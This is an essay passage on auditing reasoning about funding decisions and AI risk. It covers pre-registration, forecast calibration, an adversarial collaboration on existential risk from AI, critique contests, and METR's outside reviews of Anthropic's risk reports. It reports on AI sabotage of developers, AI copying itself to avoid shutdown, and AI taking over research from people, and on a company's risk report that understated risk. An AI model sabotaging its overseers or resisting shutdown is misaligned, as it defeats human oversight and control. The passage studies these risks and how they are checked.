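On the officer's estimates, A is worth 0.20 × 10 − 0.30 × 3 = 1.1, nearly twice as much as B. But each of the four inputs has a break-even value inside its range, and if all four moved against A by a factor of only 1.09, A and B would be worth the same. The officer and the board can both see before the decision that A's lead is fragile.

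Suppose the outsiders agree with the officer about everything except the chance that the company changes a release, which they put at 13%. A's total falls to 0.4 and the rule selects B. The officer may have a good reason to think the outsiders are wrong, such as a private assurance from the company, and can ask the board to overrule them. If the board agrees, the file will include that decision. After twenty grants, anyone can check how often the board overruled the outsiders and whether those decisions nearly always favoured the option staff had wanted from the start.

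The form records the moral weights mostly to stop anyone changing them later. Counting future lives would multiply the values of A and B by the same amount, so their order would stay the same, but either could then beat malaria nets at almost any probability of success. An officer whose estimates had fallen sharply could therefore start counting future lives to keep A or B ahead of the nets.

### Where registration fails

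Pre-registration restrains an expected-value argument less than a clinical trial, because somebody already knows most of the data. A heart researcher can't know in advance which patients will die, but a grant officer can do the calculation first, adjust the options and ranges until the preferred option wins comfortably, and then register them. Registration restrains only what is still unknown, such as outsiders' estimates and later events. It also doesn't show why the officer left out a better option, so someone other than the grant's sponsor should be able to add one before the form is final.

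Registration also works badly for single decisions. Suppose the company never changes a release. That outcome was 80% likely under the officer's estimate of 20% and 95% likely under a pessimist's estimate of 5%, so it shifts the odds toward the pessimist by a factor of less than 1.2. Twenty similar grants would distinguish the two estimates much better. If each grant had a 20% chance of success, there would be only a 7% chance of seeing fewer than two successes.

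Whoever writes a rule can usually change it later, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. Registration can't prevent this, but it keeps the earlier version available so outsiders can compare the two. The rule also needs thresholds, because without them its author can meet it without changing it. Open Philanthropy's follow-up questions about OpenAI lacked thresholds.

### Forecasts that funders have scored

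Open Philanthropy already does part of this. Its staff can add dated forecasts to the internal document in which they recommend a grant. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reports that by March 2022 staff had made 2,850 forecasts and scored 743 of them as true or false.

| Stated probability | Forecasts scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 44 | 11% |
| 20% to 30% | 73 | 27% |
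| 40% to 50% | 151 | 46% |
| 60% to 70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70% to 80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80% to 90% | 41 | 83% |
| Above 90% | 8 | 63% |

This is a good record except in the last row, where five out of eight forecasts came true. If such events happened 95% of the time, the chance of five or fewer coming true would be less than 1%, but eight forecasts is a tiny sample.

The forecasts were worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.217. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. Prieto, who says staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, wasn't sure that spending longer on them would be worthwhile.

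Motivated reasoning is hard to find in this record because the table mixes forecasts of good and bad news. Suppose staff give a 70% chance to each of a hundred successes they hope for and a hundred problems they fear, and 60 of the successes and 80 of the problems happen. The staff were too optimistic about both, yet 70% of all the events happened, as forecast. Scoring the two kinds of forecast separately would expose the optimism.

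The person who made a forecast usually also scores it, and may interpret an unclear outcome generously. Another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring, mainly because staff wait until a grant comes up for renewal, and these may have turned out differently from the scored ones. The forecasts also appear in a document that argues for the grant, so an investigator who wants it approved has a reason to sound confident.

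GiveWell also checked its forecasts in *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), using the 198 that had results out of the 660 its researchers made between 2021 and 2023. Events the researchers thought unlikely happened somewhat more often than they expected, and events they thought likely happened somewhat less often. That looks more like ordinary overconfidence than wishful thinking, though the same mixing problem applies. The one clear bias GiveWell found was that it and the organisations it works with are often too optimistic about how long things will take.

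Most of these forecasts are about outcomes such as hiring staff or reaching a milestone within a few years. For an AI grant, they would test the early steps of the argument but not the last one, whether existential risk fell. Older records don't help much with that last step. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for forecasts that reached ten years or more ahead, and many were too vague to score. A funder can at least avoid that mistake by writing forecasts that a stranger could mark true or false.

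### Sceptics and worriers agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and say beforehand which results would count against each of them. None of them can then easily dismiss the result by saying that their opponents rigged the study. For example, Bowes and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right*, brought together supporters of three rival ideas about whether people's politics affect how readily they update their beliefs on evidence. The group pre-registered two studies with 6,181 participants.

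Most people who have tried adversarial collaboration recommend it, but seldom because it changed anyone's mind. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. Most found the projects harder than ordinary research but thought the results were better. About a third reported changing their beliefs. One said that people don't change their minds much, but "just open them a little wider." These responses may be too favorable, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

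The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with existential risk from AI in April and May 2023, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments), and eleven researchers who were worried about AI. The two groups argued online and in moderated video calls for eight weeks, summarised each other's views, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds.

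| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the project | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |
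| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The small changes in participants' estimates had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. About as many sceptics raised their estimates as lowered them. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

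The sceptics and the worried group mainly disagreed about how soon AI will far surpass people, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They also differed in outlook. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long chains of theory, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived.

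One of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would report by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They calculated that the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Stubbornness is one possible explanation for such a small effect, but there is also a mathematical limit on what any question can do. A consistent person's estimate today is already the average of what it would be after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of somebody at 25% who sees a 20% chance of a reassuring event. The event would lower the estimate to 6.2% and its absence would raise it to 29.7%, and

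0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

If the sceptic also gives the event a 20% chance, neither side can expect the answer to bring their views closer on average. An event's outcome can do that only if the two sides give it different probabilities, but superforecasters and AI experts often agreed about the near future in the institute's 2022 tournament.

Finding good questions is also a skill. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) had eight AI models propose questions relevant to 293 events on a prediction market, then measured how far the market's price moved when each question was answered. The best three models only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random, though newer models have since overtaken them. This method has one advantage over the 2023 project, which is that it measures how beliefs actually moved rather than how people guessed they would react.

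The disagreement matters more for decisions about delaying AI than for decisions about funding safety research. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by 0.76 percentage points. The sceptics' final estimate of the total risk is only 0.12%, so on their figures a year's delay could not be worth it. On the worried group's estimate, the delay would break even by removing about a twenty-fifth of the risk. But at the $10 million per life that Jones used, removing a 0.12% risk of death is worth $12,000 to each person, so the sceptics should also favour a good deal of spending on safety research. Several of them called their own estimates worryingly high.

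The project couldn't show which side was reasoning from motive. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader argued that the worried group had more to lose because, if they are right, they may be among the most important people in history. A superforecaster who moves from 0.1% to 2% gives up much less. But someone known for resisting dramatic predictions also has a reputation to protect. Another reader suggested checking whether the worried group also trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they accept such arguments only for AI, that looks like special pleading. The sceptics could likewise say whether they ever accept such arguments.

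Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff suggested some of the worried participants. The sceptics prepared by reading a series of essays by Karnofsky, who had run the foundation. If anything, this setup favoured the worried side's arguments, which makes it more striking that the sceptics hardly changed their minds.

### What happened after the debate

By 2025, some forecasts from the 2022 tournament could be checked. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across four such AI results, the average probability was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts.

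Across all 38 questions that had answers, which also covered energy and weapons, the worried and sceptical groups were about equally accurate. Forecasters with better short-term records did not favour any particular view of long-term risk. The results do count against the assumption, which some sceptics had relied on, that AI will change slowly. They are much weaker evidence about what very capable AI would do.

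Events seem to have moved people more than argument did. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel that rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters' average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, roughly halving the gap between them. The superforecasters' median date for AI that outperforms top professionals at almost all desk work was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. But this is a different panel, it was asked about impact rather than danger, and 70% of the superforecasters expect AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive. So the two sides may come to agree about how powerful AI is while still disagreeing about whether it will kill people.

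### Prizes for critics and appointed dissenters

A funder that can't find a willing opponent can pay for one. GiveWell (2022) ran a contest called "Change Our Mind" for critiques of its cost-effectiveness analyses. It received 49 entries and awarded two first prizes.

The best-documented change came from a critique that preceded the contest and helped to inspire it. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group, had argued that GiveWell's estimate for deworming children ignored how the benefits fade over time. In the Happier Lives Institute's *Four prize-winning posts from 2022*, GiveWell estimates that accounting for this would make deworming charities 10% to 30% less cost-effective. GiveWell would have sent them $2–8 million less of the $55 million they had received since late 2019. It paid $20,000 for the critique, at most 1% of the money that would have been redirected.

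A contest gives strangers a reason to look for errors, but the organisation under criticism sets the questions and picks the winners. An entrant who wants a prize may do better by finding a fixable mistake than by arguing that the whole approach is wrong. However large the prize, a funder that publishes no numbers will get few useful entries, because critics need something to check.

Criticism can also prompt revisions without a prize. The blogger titotal objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute had presented a survey question from its AI panel to readers, and the institute revised its report.

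An organisation can instead appoint a staff member to argue against each proposal. In experiments that the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas than groups with an assigned devil's advocate. A likely reason is that colleagues know the devil's advocate will stop objecting when the meeting ends. More ideas don't necessarily lead to a better decision, though, and a sincere dissenter can be as biased as anyone else. Even so, a foundation considering an AI grant would probably do better to invite an outsider who has publicly opposed similar grants than to assign the job to any available staff member.

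### Outside review of AI companies' risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and has let METR check several of them against private evidence. METR (2025) saw drafts of a 2025 report on whether Claude might sabotage its developers' work, before and after Anthropic removed confidential material. A reviewer who sees both versions can tell whether the removed material would have weakened the case. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged that the evidence in a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 was mostly presented clearly.

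Two months later METR was much more critical. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey of how people used the model, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 taking over research and development from people. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this claim. The survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

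The sample size matters far more than miscounting one respondent. If fifteen people take a survey and all say no, we can be 95% confident only that at most about 18% of similar people would say yes. If one of the fifteen never answered, that limit rises to about 19%.

The miscount and the omission are weak evidence of motive, even though both made the risk look smaller, which suits a company that wants to keep selling the model. METR was checking a claim that the risk was low, so it had most reason to look for errors that understated the risk.

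METR found fault with the argument but still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of any public sign, months after release, that the model had automated an important field. A reader who had seen only one of those verdicts would have been misled.

METR also handled its own revisions well. It expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it wrote a second review that took those corrections into account. It published both reviews and told readers to start with the first, which assessed the report as originally written. Publishing only the second would have made Anthropic's reasoning look better than it was.

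| Method | Who chooses the reviewers | What they can see | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration on AI risk | The Forecasting Research Institute, with suggestions from its funder | Each other's arguments and forecasts | Estimates moved slightly, and no decision depended on them |
| GiveWell's contest | Anyone can enter, and GiveWell picks the winners | GiveWell's published analyses | GiveWell expected an earlier critique to change some recommendations, at least slightly |
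| Devil's advocate | Usually whoever is in charge | Whatever the rest of the group sees | Nemeth's groups had fewer good ideas than with a sincere dissenter |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Anthropic decides what to share and with whom | Confidential drafts and other private material | METR expected Anthropic to correct its report, but the model was already on sale |

The last row shows the main weakness of these reviews. METR had better access than any of the other critics, but its May review came too late to affect the release. Anthropic can also decide not to invite anyone. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports. In his blog commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the Trust hadn't done so for the August edition. There may have been a harmless reason, but a company that decides case by case can skip outside review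 of the reports it expects to fare badly.

METR's work with several companies at once is harder for any one of them to steer. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' permission. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Reviews like this could also test Anthropic's claim to be safer than its rivals. They would have more influence if, before training a model, the companies agreed to let someone else choose the reviewers and not to release the model until the review was public.
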